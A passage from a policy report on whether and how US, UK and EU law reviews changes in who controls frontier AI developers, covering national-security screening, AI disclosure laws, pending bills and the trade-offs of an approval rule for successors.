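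The vague legal test made this possible. An official judging "the public interest" can consider how a network covers politics, but one limited to technical skill and money needs a pretext to ask for anything else. The lack of a deadline also strengthened the official's position. Suppose the invented company loses $100 million for each month that its new controller waits for consent. If the review can last a year, an official can demand a concession worth up to $1.2 billion. If consent is automatic after 60 days without a decision, that falls to about $200 million, unless the official is willing to refuse outright and defend the refusal in court.

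### National-security review

Both the US and Britain screen acquisitions of AI companies for threats to national security, but the American system mainly covers foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business, as well as some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data. A full review takes roughly three to four months, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to unwind it. The committee cannot review an inheritance by an American citizen, even one who is also a citizen of another country. It might be able to review an inheritance by a foreigner, but the rules are written for mergers, purchases and similar transactions, and it is unclear whether a bequest would count.

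Defence contracts may matter more. A company cleared for secret work must report a change of ownership to the government. If the new controller can't get a clearance, the company generally has to exclude that person from the classified work or risk losing the work. Officials could use this to influence a succession at SpaceX, or at another AI company that depends on such contracts, even without a formal power to approve the new controller.

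Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British as well as foreign buyers. Anyone who acquires more than a quarter of the shares or votes in a company in certain sensitive sectors, which include parts of AI, must get the government's clearance first, and a deal completed without it is void. The government has 30 working days to clear the deal or begin a longer assessment. It can also reverse some deals after they close. In November 2022 it ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, to sell at least 86% of a Welsh semiconductor plant Nexperia had taken over sixteen months earlier.

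The British test is whether someone gains control, and the Act doesn't limit this to purchases, so it might apply to an heir or even a surviving founder. If Larry Page died and Sergey Brin voted both men's shares for nine months, Brin alone would have a majority of the votes at the parent of London-based Google DeepMind. But the Act concerns national security, so a careless heir with no foreign ties would be hard to stop under it.

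### What AI laws require when control changes

No AI law in force in California, New York or the European Union lets an official approve or reject a new controller. The leading federal proposals, as published or reported, would not either.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Under the law, a change of controller triggers no notice, review or new duty. Any controller, new or old, who made a material change to the framework would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A controller who sharply cut the safety team's resources without changing the framework would not have to publish anything, though the cuts might break the company's legal duty to follow its own framework.

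New York comes closest to treating ownership as a safety matter. From January 1, 2027, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026) will require a statement naming the developer's main owners. The developer must renew it every two years, when ownership of a frontier model is transferred, or when the information changes materially. A privately held developer must list everyone with an interest of 5% or more, so if someone inherited a tenth of OpenAI, the company would have to tell the state. But if the developer or its parent is listed on a stock exchange, only interests of 50% or more count.

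That threshold could leave out almost every person who controls a frontier developer. Zuckerberg and Musk each have a majority of the votes with less than half of the shares. Neither the disclosure section nor the definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* make clear whether "interest" means shares or votes. If it means shares, xAI might name only SpaceX, and Anthropic might name nobody. The state office in charge could fix this by regulation. The fine for failing to file or correct a statement is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, and no provision lets the office reject an owner.

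The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model, whoever owns the provider. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the Act does not require it to report a new controller.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a public register of large frontier developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, these developers would have to disclose their beneficial owners. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no review of those owners. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but concern about a new controller would not be grounds for an order.

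Two newer proposals would go further than FRONTIER on safety. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. These duties concern models and conduct, so they would apply equally to a founder and an heir.

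| Law or proposal | Status | What a change of controller triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Ownership disclosure starts in January 2027 | An updated filing in some cases, but no review |
| EU AI Act | In force | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Owners disclosed on a register, but no review |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No reported duty |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No reported duty |

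In older industries, licensing gives regulators a say over new owners. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but legislators have since moved towards published safety frameworks, which do not cover ownership.

### Should frontier developers need approval?

The case for an approval rule is that an unsuitable successor could do irreversible harm before being removed, so it is better to check them before they take control. A reviewer could ask who the successor is, what experience they have, who will run safety, and whether the safety budget is secure for several years, much as the NRC asks about money for cleaning up a site.

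The review would not be much work, because the country has about five leading developers and a regulator might see one new controller every few years. The regulator would still need expert staff, since judging whether a successor understands loss-of-control risks takes people who understand them too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of a similar limit on a proposed federal check on model releases, which would bind only as far as the government's AI testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up.

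An approval rule would still miss many risks. It would test heirs but probably exempt the founders already in control, whose abilities can also decline and whose views can change. Officials can check a successor's experience and finances, but they cannot check how much profit that person will give up for strangers' safety in ten years. An American rule also would not cover whoever succeeds Liang Wenfeng at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

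Approval rules are even harder to write for trusts. If every new Anthropic trustee needed government consent, the government could veto the people who choose most of the company's board. But if no trustee needed it, all of them could be replaced without a review. A rule could require a review only when a majority of the trustees had changed since the last review, but with one-year terms, that could happen often.

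The larger danger is that a president could use the approval power for political ends. If the administration whose demands Anthropic resisted in February 2026 had also been deciding whether to approve the company's next controller, it would have had another way to make Anthropic give in. An AI company may matter more to a president than a television network does, because it could supply the surveillance, hacking and automated labour that the *AI-enabled coups* report warns about. A president who could reject successors until a loyal one appeared would hold the kind of concentrated power that the review was supposed to prevent.

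Better drafting would reduce this risk. A statute could limit the test to competence, security and safety resources, set a deadline, require written reasons and forbid conditions on unrelated matters. It could also provide for court review modeled on the FRONTIER Act's summary, under which the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing and the developer could then go to court. But the FCC already had several commissioners and a public vote, and in Paramount's case these led to a dissent but did not change the outcome.

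A weaker rule might get most of the benefit while giving the government much less leverage over the company. A new controller would have to notify the regulator and pay for a new outside assessment of the company's safety work, and could not loosen the published safety framework until the assessment was finished. Officials could not refuse the successor, so they would have less to bargain with, but they could still stop a dangerous model under whatever general powers they had. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supports independent monitors inside AI companies, who would make such a rule easier to enforce because they would already know how the company worked. However, an obviously unfit heir would keep voting control.

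Either rule would need to cover the first days after a death. The next trustee of Musk's largest trust could vote his shares almost at once and replace most of SpaceX's board long before a bank-style 90-day deadline. In the meantime, a temporary holder could vote the shares to keep the existing directors, but not to replace them or sell the company.
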